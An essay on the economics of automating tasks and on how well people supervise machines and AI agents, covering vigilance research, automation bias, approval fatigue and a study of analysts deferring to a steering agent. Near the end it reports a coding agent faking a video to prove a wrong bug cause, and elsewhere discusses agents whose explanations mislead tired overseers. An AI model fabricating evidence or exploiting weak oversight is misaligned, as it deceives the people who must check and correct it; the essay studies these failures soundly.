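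The worker did the same task at a quality of 0.333. Ignoring the machine's cost, the firm therefore gains by replacing the worker on this task with a machine less than half as good. If the firm had compared the two on this task alone, it would have kept the worker on it.

The requirement gets stricter as automation proceeds. With one task already automated, output is q/4. Automating a second changes it to q², which is higher only if q is above 0.25. Automating the last task improves output only if the machine does it better than a person who spends all day on it. People are therefore hardest to replace in the last task, although replacing them there saves the firm the whole wage.

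Gans and Goldfarb also show that when machines have a rental price, firms may adopt them in bundles. Suppose that a machine of quality 0.8 rents for 0.25 per task, in the same units as output. One machine raises output from 0.037 to 0.2, which doesn't cover the rent. Two machines raise it to 0.64, which covers both rents and leaves 0.14. At this price, the firm does best with no machines until their quality reaches about 0.73, and then automates two tasks at once. Steady improvement in machine quality from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore not change the job.

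Pay can rise under partial automation because the remaining tasks now multiply a larger output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements. Their conclusion concerns the value of a worker, but the number of workers also depends on how much customers buy. aleximas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, the firm needs one worker. The firm may hire more workers if lower prices bring in many more customers.

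The number of tasks in a job also affects whether a company will automate them. A company considering a 10-million-dollar investment to automate one task gains much more if that task is the only one left, because it then saves the entire wage. aleximas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job consists mostly of driving, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores. A reader's comment under the essay adds that in a job with twenty complementary tasks, firms may have little reason to automate the last few until outside progress has made nearly all of them easy to automate. The worker could therefore become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose the job.

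The weakest assumption is that quality grows in proportion to time. An approver who gets twice as long for each insurance claim will probably catch more errors, but not twice as many, because the obvious ones are caught first. If the extra time didn't improve quality at all, the machine in the three-task example would have to match the worker's own 0.333 to be worth using. Managers may also use the freed time to assign more cases. Each case then gets no more attention than before, and the worker loses what economists call the focus effect, the benefit of concentrating on fewer tasks.

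### Chains of steps

In many offices, one step feeds the next, so a person who does a step in the middle has to receive work from a machine and pass it back. The O-ring model doesn't account for the order of steps, but Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model these transfers in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result, which they call augmentation. AI can also do several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the last. They call this an AI chain and use "automated" only for the unchecked steps inside it, a narrower meaning than is common in human factors.

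If a check finds a failure, the AI starts the whole chain again, so the expected human time is the time for one check of the last step divided by the probability that every step succeeds. Suppose a check takes 4 minutes, including the prompt, and three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. By hand, the middle step takes a person 5 minutes, and each outer step takes more than 4.4 minutes. Considered alone, the middle step is faster by hand, because using AI would take an expected 4/0.6, or 6.7, minutes of checking. But if a person does the middle step and checks the AI's work on each outer step separately, the whole job takes an expected 13.9 minutes of human time, compared with 8.2 minutes if the AI does all three steps as a chain.

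| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected human minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI does each step, with a check after each | 4/0.9 + 4/0.6 + 4/0.9 | 15.6 |
| A person does the middle step; AI does the others, with a check after each | 4/0.9 + 5 + 4/0.9 | 13.9 |
| AI chains the first two steps, then does the third, with two checks | 4/(0.9 × 0.6) + 4/0.9 | 11.9 |
| AI chains all three steps, with one check | 4/(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) | 8.2 |

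The firm saves time by giving AI the step at which the person is better. More than half of the runs fail, but repeating them takes less time than stopping twice on the way. Even if AI succeeded at the middle step only 36% of the time, the full chain would take no longer than the arrangement in which a person does that step. In a more extreme example from Demirer and colleagues, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. The chain takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to the person or AI, whichever is better at that step alone.

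The arrangement of steps can therefore matter as much as their number. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm uses no AI if the two kinds of step alternate, but it has AI do the two it does fairly well if they are next to each other. An exposure index would give both arrangements the same score.

The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking a single step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that some extra checking time wouldn't change the logic. In their three-step example, the full chain beats giving a human the middle step as long as its check takes less than 6.75 minutes, which is a fairly wide margin. But a reviewer who has to reconstruct how an analysis reached its conclusion could easily need longer.

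The other assumption is that the check catches every failure, wherever in the chain it happened. If the check instead missed one failure in five, about 17% of the results the person accepts from the full chain would be wrong. If a careful person did the middle step and checked the other two separately, also missing one failure in five, about 4% would be wrong. The chain would still save time, but part of the saving would come from accepting more bad work.

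The worker's knowledge of the process changes with the time they spend on it. Steps inside a chain run "entirely beneath their awareness", as Demirer and colleagues put it, and the job requires only the skill to check the last step. Allianz's handling of food claims comes close to this pattern, because the employee reviews only the final summary. In the model, the company could add another reliable agent before the summary without taking more of the employee's time, and the employee might not notice.

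In the model, such jobs could become either broader or narrower. A worker who needs less skill for each task can cover more tasks at a reasonable wage. But the time less skilled workers spend handing work over to a colleague also costs less, which makes it cheaper to divide the work.

### Evidence for chaining

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions with records of how people use Claude, which researchers at Anthropic had matched to O\*NET, an American database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so a language model supplied the order. They also used business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, where practitioners had recorded the order. To find out which steps in these processes AI performs, they had to match each step to the most similar O\*NET task, and many had no match.

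The first prediction was that the steps AI performs would occur in runs. They did so more than chance would explain in both sources, but the runs were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. The second prediction was that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. When the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did a neighbouring one, after allowing for differences between occupations or types of task. Whether AI did the steps two places away made no clear difference. The researchers could not run this test on the business processes, which contained too few comparable steps.

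The third prediction was that AI would do less of a job if the steps it could do were scattered. In the business processes, one standard deviation more scattering went with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use. In the occupations, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the order of steps, which a language model supplied, is too rough to reveal the effect. That is plausible, but their broadest source still does not support the prediction.

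The researchers describe all these results as associations. Neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the controls miss, so AI could be good at both without any chaining. The usage records also don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps, and the researchers counted assisted and automatic use together. The tests support the claim that AI use clusters, but they provide much less evidence that people have stopped looking at the middle steps.

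### When checking costs more than doing

In the chaining model, a firm always pays for the final check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask when a firm would rather skip it. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as they grow. The cost to verify is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is good, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether investing in a start-up was a good decision. Experience lowers the cost to verify because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

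Experts are expensive, though. If one checker has twice the experience of another but earns three times as much, verification by the more experienced checker costs 50% more. The most experienced people may therefore be too expensive for the tasks that need them.

A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than a person's wage, and pays for verification if its verification budget covers the cost. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

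| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Low | Affordable | A short piece of code that a programmer can test at once |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Low | Too high | A huge AI-written codebase that nobody can afford to read line by line |
| Human Artisan Zone | High | Affordable | Repairing a leak in an old building |
| Pure Tacit Zone | High | Too high | Choosing a research direction that may take decades to pay off |

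People keep doing the tasks in the last two zones, and in the Safe Industrial Zone they keep checking the results. In the Runaway Risk Zone they may keep no role, although mistakes are hardest to find there. Catalini and colleagues expect that zone to grow, because computing power can expand much faster than human experience. They also expect human experience to shrink as junior workers lose the routine work they used to learn from.

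Firms have a reason to use the machine in that zone anyway. Suppose a person does a task for 50 dollars, an agent does it for 1 dollar, and checking the agent's work costs 60 dollars. In one case out of a hundred, the agent makes a serious mistake that causes 10,000 dollars of damage, an average of 100 dollars per case. If the firm bears only a fifth of the damage, an unchecked agent costs it 1 + 20 = 21 dollars, compared with 50 for a person and 61 for a checked agent. Including the damage that falls on others, the unchecked agent costs 101 dollars, about twice as much as the person. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would keep the person.

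The harm works like pollution, but Catalini and colleagues emphasise that the harmful output looks like good output until the damage appears. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality. They measure it by multiplying the amount of agent labour by the share that nobody has verified and by how far the agents have drifted from what people intended. Adding agents increases the harm unless checking or alignment improves to match.

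Catalini and colleagues' headline measure, the Measurability Gap, is less reliable than their four zones. It is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero, but the two sets may overlap by as little as 20% of all tasks, which would leave 40% in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the size of this zone drives the risk. They don't measure either cost curve, so their claim that the zone is growing depends on the argument that computing power grows faster than human expertise.

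### Whether verification needs people

That argument fails if machines can do the checking, as they often can in mathematics. A proof checker confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, regardless of the proof's length or whether a person could have found it. A person still has to make sure that the theorem as written is the one they meant, but that is usually a far smaller job. Catalini and colleagues accept this, listing mathematical proofs and protein folding under "easy verification", where people can use a result safely without understanding how the machine found it.

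These economists also define verification in a way that protects their conclusion. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass a set of tests, they reclassify it as execution, which machines can do. Only checks that nobody has managed to measure count as human verification. Verification then stays with people partly by definition, and the argument depends on how much unmeasured checking remains. The amount could be large in corporate strategy and tiny in arithmetic, and it shrinks whenever someone designs a good test.

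AI can also check work that has no formal test. An agent can read another agent's report and look for mistakes, as some already do at Anthropic, and this gets cheaper as computing does. Catalini and colleagues reply that two systems with the same design or training data are likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and a checker misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the results are undetected errors. If the checker misses 80% of this particular agent's errors, 8% are. A manager who knows only that the second system checked everything can't tell which rate applies.

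This is a good objection to having a model check its own work or that of a closely related model. It applies less to a checker that runs the code, consults a separate database or was trained differently, and not at all to a proof checker, which didn't learn from the same text. Human reviewers also share blind spots, especially if they trained in the same office. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared errors is large but don't estimate it, and the relevant comparison is with the errors a tired person makes when reading summaries.

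Their strongest argument concerns human checkers, who sometimes wait years for the truth to emerge. This delay also makes verification difficult for machines, but it doesn't reserve the task for people. If experts can shorten the wait by predicting outcomes, a machine with a good enough record of past outcomes may learn to do so too. People keep the work only while their predictions are better or someone insists on having them.

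### Whether human bottlenecks last

A bottleneck is a task that limits the output of everything else. If such tasks stay human, people can remain valuable even after machines do nearly all the work. In a 2026 paper summarised by Catalini and colleagues, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued that automation brings explosive growth only when it removes every bottleneck, or weak link, in production. Catalini and colleagues consider verification the last weak link.

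Restrepo, by contrast, concluded in 2025 that "we won't be missed" as workers. In the economy he describes, as Catalini and colleagues summarise it, machines eventually take over every task that growth depends on. People can still work, mostly in supplementary tasks, and their wages approach the value that the computing power needed to replace them could produce elsewhere. Total wages end up no lower than before the change, but labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing expands.

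Catalini and colleagues answer that people will be missed, because unverified machine output is worth less than it appears. They and Restrepo disagree mainly about whether machines will eventually check work as well as they do it. Restrepo's conclusion requires that they will, while Catalini and colleagues assume that machines will remain unable to do some of the checking. Progress in formal proof and automated testing suggests that people will be left with fewer checks than they do today.

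In Farboodi and colleagues' model, doing a task produces the data that trains machines to do it. Full automation follows if it is hard enough to substitute one task for another, relative to how quickly extra data loses its value. It also follows if data from each task can help with others through some chain of related tasks. If neither condition holds, machines may concentrate on the tasks that already have plentiful data and leave the rest to people.

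In Farboodi and colleagues' model, wages rise at first and then stagnate when tasks are complementary. In the O-ring model, complementary tasks protect workers, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Farboodi and colleagues agree that this holds while the machines' abilities stay fixed. Over time, however, the economy needs more of the tasks that only people can do, and as people do more of them, their work supplies the data that machines lacked. If automation stays partial because tasks are easy to substitute, wages can keep growing.

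Full automation could still take a very long time. Farboodi and colleagues find that, if the stock of capital is fixed, the human share of tasks declines as a power law, which means it falls more and more slowly. In a simple case, if people did half of all tasks after ten years, they would do a quarter after twenty and an eighth after forty. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but using people would still be cheaper, as with the clerk who keeps the disputed claims.

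The people in that tail might be well paid, so they would find it hard to see the overall change. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as human as long as machines can't do at least one of its core tasks. Near full automation, total labour income and the number of human jobs can shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not collapse. If 100 jobs paying $50,000 each became five jobs at the same salary, total pay would fall by 95% but average pay would stay the same.

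## Monitoring a machine and taking over from it

Organisations often have a person supervise an automated system to catch its failures. This makes the system safer only if the supervisor notices the failure, understands what is wrong, has the time and authority to act, and then does better than the machine. The chances of success at each step multiply, so a supervisor who succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time rescues only about 41% of the failures.

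Supervisors also step in when nothing is wrong. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. A supervisor who corrects 41% of those errors fixes about eight. If they also overrule the machine in 1% of the 980 cases it got right, they add about ten errors, so the results are slightly worse than they would have been without a supervisor. Researchers have measured most of the quantities in this calculation, but rarely all of them in one workplace.

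### Noticing the failure

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who published the results in 1948, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. It did this 12 times every half hour, among about 1,800 steps. Participants missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. The performance of those who were told after each jump whether they had caught it hardly declined.

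Such experiments were behind Bainbridge's doubts about asking people to monitor automatic plants. But few jobs are as uneventful as watching a blank dial, so the half-hour figure is a poor guide to how long a particular operator will stay alert. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel addressed automation more directly, and found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller doing the same task. A person controlling the system by hand gets constant feedback on how it responds.

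Rare things are also harder to notice. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, participants searched cluttered images for a tool, roughly as an airport screener searches luggage for a knife. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

A more reliable machine therefore tends to get a less reliable supervisor. This doesn't necessarily make the whole system more dangerous, because fewer failures get through even though the supervisor contributes less. In 1,000 images, someone who misses 7% of 500 tools leaves 35 undetected, while someone who misses 30% of 10 tools leaves three.

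### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less when it has usually worked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A claims employee who stops opening the photographs attached to a claim is complacent. An employee shows automation bias if they open the photographs, see a television among the spoiled food, and still approve the payment because the machine's summary recommends it.

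In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students made errors that resemble both. They performed a simplified flying task with gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

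Complacency depends heavily on what else a person has to do. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave people two manual tasks and an automated engine monitor to supervise. Participants missed far more of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When supervising the monitor was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures in both conditions.

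In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and bias overlap, because both involve how people distribute their attention. Some people who follow wrong advice have looked at the information that contradicts it without taking it in. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and neither simple practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevent them.

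A missed failure doesn't by itself show that a supervisor was complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that a person with several tasks should check a reliable machine only occasionally, and will then miss some failures even with a perfect checking strategy. To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that the supervisor checked less often than the risk justified, which accident investigators seldom do. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a clearer case of complacency than most, because she had her eyes off the road.

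Relying on automation can sometimes hurt experts more than less skilled people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small sample, but the result is plausible. Skilled readers can find cancers that the software leaves unmarked, so their accuracy suffers more if they treat unmarked areas as safe.

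### Grasping what is wrong

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed the concept, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot may perceive that the airspeed reading has dropped without comprehending that the sensor has iced over, and so be unable to project what the aircraft will do.

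In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris used a navigation task to study the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been supervising automation are slow or clumsy when they have to take over. Participants chose routes unaided, chose them with varying amounts of help from an expert system, or let the system choose. When the system failed, those who had left everything to it took longest to decide. They had perceived about as much as the others but understood less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively working out a route to passively receiving one. The crew of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, never understood that their aircraft had stalled, although a stall warning sounded repeatedly.

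Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to see how these effects change with the degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more at one stage of a task or takes over later stages. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, as Allianz's payout agent does when it proposes a sum.

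Most of these experiments used simplified tasks, and the trade-off may be weaker in real workplaces. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) found no such trade-off among licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. These operators had years of training and worked in crews, unlike most laboratory participants. Design also matters, and Vu and colleagues cite a nuclear study in which operators supervised better when the display showed which automatic components were running and how they interacted.

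People can also watch a failure happen without recognising it. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a highly but not perfectly reliable self-steering car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car headed for a stationary object in its lane. Twenty-one drivers hit it, although they were looking at it and reminders had kept their hands on the wheel. They apparently expected the car to avoid it, and a gaze-tracking camera would not have detected that mistaken expectation.

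Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that AI agents that are safe individually can fail when they work together, for example by passing on and reinforcing one another's errors. A claims employee could check the weather agent and the coverage agent, find that each had done its job, and still miss that they had used different dates for the storm.

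### Time and authority

Much of the evidence on takeover times comes from driving simulators, in which a partly automated car drives until an alarm sounds and the person must take the wheel. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and slower if they were holding a phone or tablet.

These figures mostly measure the first touch of the wheel or brake, which people can manage before they understand the situation. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but braked harder and checked their surroundings less. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over.

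Some drivers also take much longer than average to take over. In a study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 people took over when there was no emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. As Vu and colleagues note, people may take longer when they feel no time pressure, so the slow times don't show what those drivers would do in danger. But a warning time based on the average leaves many drivers too little time. All these studies also had an alarm, whereas the drivers in the test-track experiment had to detect the failure without one.

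Office workers usually have more time than drivers to take over from a machine, but not always. An agent that sends hundreds of messages an hour without approval may do damage before anyone reads the first one, even if the supervisor has an emergency switch.

A person may also have the authority to intervene but lack the knowledge to use it. Boeing added software to its 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down, and pilots did not know it existed. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, and the software kept pushing it down. They could have disabled it with a pair of switches, but only if they had recognised the problem. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) connects the two MAX crashes with the manufacturer's insistence that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training.

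Authority at work also depends on incentives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies choose overseers who do not benefit from approving the output, and remove targets that reward volume alone. A claims employee with a quota of 80 cases a day may be allowed to refuse any payment, but each refusal takes time, which makes the quota harder to meet.

### Whether the person does better

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is modest but statistically significant.

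The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. People who are better at the task also seem to be better at judging when to trust the machine. These results weaken the usual safety argument, since companies tend to automate tasks that the machine already does better.

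People can make a good machine perform worse by intervening too often. Vu and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which participants supervised automation far more capable than themselves. The participants felt they were contributing too little and intervened more often than necessary.

People can also give a machine's advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists with and without AI predictions, and found that the predictions did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists partly undervalued the AI's information relative to their own. They also treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not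 both.

A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), too recent for the meta-analysis, fits the same pattern. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't use it. The researchers had written its prompt carefully, while the doctors had no training in using it, so the doctors' scores may reflect inexperience with the tool as much as poor judgement. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and later models are stronger, which makes them harder for a doctor to improve on.

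The results that Vaccaro and colleagues combined came mostly from decision tasks, such as classifying images or forecasting outcomes. Only about a tenth came from creating text or other content, where combinations of people and AI did better. People contribute differently when they direct the work. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that users who knew a project's subject well succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, while coding skill mattered less. Experts may choose different projects from beginners, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

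Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of safety. A supervisor who gets ten ordinary cases wrong each year but prevents an explosion lowers average accuracy and is still worth having. Few experiments include failures that are both rare and disastrous, so the research provides little evidence about the cases for which many industries keep a supervisor.

### People supervising AI agents

A person supervising an AI agent often has to approve its actions one at a time, such as editing a file or running a command. These approvals are needed so often, and the actions are so often harmless, that people stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. It occurs even though the software pauses for approval, which should solve Mackworth's problem because the person doesn't have to watch for a rare signal.

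A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve an agent's requests by reflex. The usual evidence for reflexive approval is that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and Vidmar (2026) interprets the figure this way in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why*. But suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful user who refuses all 20, plus 50 harmless ones out of caution, approves 93%. A user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but on average stops only one or two of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, a company has to know which requests they refused.

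Mitchell and colleagues give other reasons to expect poor oversight. The person overseeing an agent is also its user and has their own work to finish. Agents produce text faster than anyone can read it, as happens at Anthropic, and an agent's explanation of an action may not reflect what caused it. Experienced programmers respond with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

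Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who spends months approving an agent's work gets less practice in gathering evidence, considering alternatives and recognising what looks wrong, the abilities that oversight requires. The claim combines fatigue during a long session with a lasting loss of ability. The older monitoring experiments support the claim about fatigue well. For the lasting loss, much of the evidence in their paper concerns students and other chatbot users who weren't overseeing an agent, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. The claim is plausible, but to test it, researchers would need to follow the same overseers for months and measure how many planted errors they catch.

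Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents using approval as a sign of success, a tired user who approves a smooth summary without reading it reinforces smooth summaries. The next version produces more of them, which makes users even less likely to read carefully. This can happen without anyone intending it, but only if developers train on approvals without checking them against something else, such as whether the code later failed.

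### Experts who followed the agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on a different kind of oversight, in which the agent makes no mistake and the expert is there to exercise judgement. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended either expanding or ending it.

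*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis that involved four choices with no single right answer: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, which of two statistical comparisons to use, whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. The analysts did not know that the researchers had flipped a coin for each choice to decide which option the agent would favour, or that they had instructed it to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

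*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against an expected 50% if the agent had no influence. They chose an option only 14% of the time when the agent favoured the other one, so the paper puts the effect at 72 percentage points.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier flips largely determined the recommendation. Predictions based on those flips alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

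Both options were defensible every time, so the figure measures the analysts' deference, not their error. Their work may even have been better than usual. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. If the two groups were comparable, an employer who cared only about sound, quick analysis would want its staff to use the agent.

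The employer loses an independent opinion. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that an agent with no assigned preference made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If a hundred teams used it, most would probably measure the same outcome and weight farms in the same way. Their agreement would look like confirmation from a hundred experts, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none, but much of the agreement would come from one model's default choices.

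The analysts' accounts wouldn't reveal this either. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which estate agents' valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did, but most of the estate agents denied that it had influenced them.

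People may defer less in ordinary work, because in this study the researchers told the agent to favour one side, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not the field. For 77% of the choices, the agent presented its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion to give up. Accepting a reasonable argument in that situation is not a failure of judgement, though the analysts heard only one side. It is more worrying that analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

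### Remedies and how far they have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds. The table shows how each might work in an office where people approve insurance payments.

| Remedy | What it involves | In a claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Making people think before they approve | The employee enters a sum before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | Asking for human attention only where it is needed | Software checks the arithmetic; the employee judges the evidence |
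| Behavioural monitoring | Measuring how well oversight is working | Managers plant false claims and count how many employees catch |
| Training and exercises | Keeping up knowledge of the work and of common AI errors | Staff settle some claims without AI every month |
| Workload and scheduling | Limiting fatigue | Employees change tasks after an hour of approvals |
| Role design | Choosing suitable overseers and rewarding careful work | Refusing a doubtful claim doesn't count against a quota |

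The paper reports no experiment and calls for others to evaluate its proposals, some of which have support from earlier research. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several kinds of friction, including having people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants who faced friction followed wrong suggestions less often than those who only received a suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed many. They also liked the most effective designs least, so a company that sells AI tools has a commercial reason not to use them.

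The farm study gives a rough idea of how much committing to a view early might help. Analysts who had stated a position still gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 86% overall. But those analysts had chosen to take a position, so they may have been more confident than most. Requiring everyone to write down a view first might help less.

Some evidence supports changing tasks. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated task to people for ten minutes and found that they detected more failures after the automation resumed. Airports have long projected images of fake weapons onto screeners' displays to test and maintain their attention, much as Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' output. But planted errors work only if they resemble real ones. Programmers who learn to spot a misspelt file name may still miss a subtle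 change to a security setting. Monitoring staff this way is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to punish people.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and needs the person to follow a long plan as it unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to expect it to fail. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They reply that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

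They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, since no one has shown that agents can be that reliable. But if even imperfect agents make fewer mistakes than their overseers introduce by overruling them, routine approvals do harm. It may then be better to use people for a few decisions with serious consequences, as decision design already suggests.

### Failures that nobody records

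Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel, Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to judging people mainly by their errors. Accident reports describe times when people failed to save a system, but usually nobody writes a report when someone prevents an accident by adjusting a setting early.

Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it. The two always differ, because no designer can foresee every condition. People adapt by varying what they do, and human factors engineers then treat this variation as a source of error to remove through training, procedures or more automation. In one of their examples, from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods, a hospital installed new equipment for monitoring heart patients during surgery. The standard display made it hard to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation staff connected, labelled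 and adjusted the sensors in a particular order to build a more useful screen. They called this the "normal" screen, although the designers had never planned it.

The same thing happens with AI agents. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a video that seemed to prove it. Something felt wrong, so Luu reproduced the bug by hand and found that the video came from an artificial browser environment built to fake the result. The agent's next answer was correct. Without Luu's account, the only trace of the episode would be a successful repair.

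*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, roughly compares how often pilots handle equipment malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Jet airliners made about 244 million flights in ten years, and observers had found that crews dealt with a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, which implies roughly 49 million flights with a malfunction. Over the same period there were 388 accidents, and human error contributed to perhaps 80% of them, or 310. Pilots therefore managed a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

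This comparison shows that it is misleading to cite the share of accidents involving human error as proof that removing people would make flying safer. But it isn't a count of lives saved, since most of the malfunctions were minor and many aircraft would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. The missing data also don't all favour people, because near misses that people cause go unrecorded too when someone or something corrects them in time.

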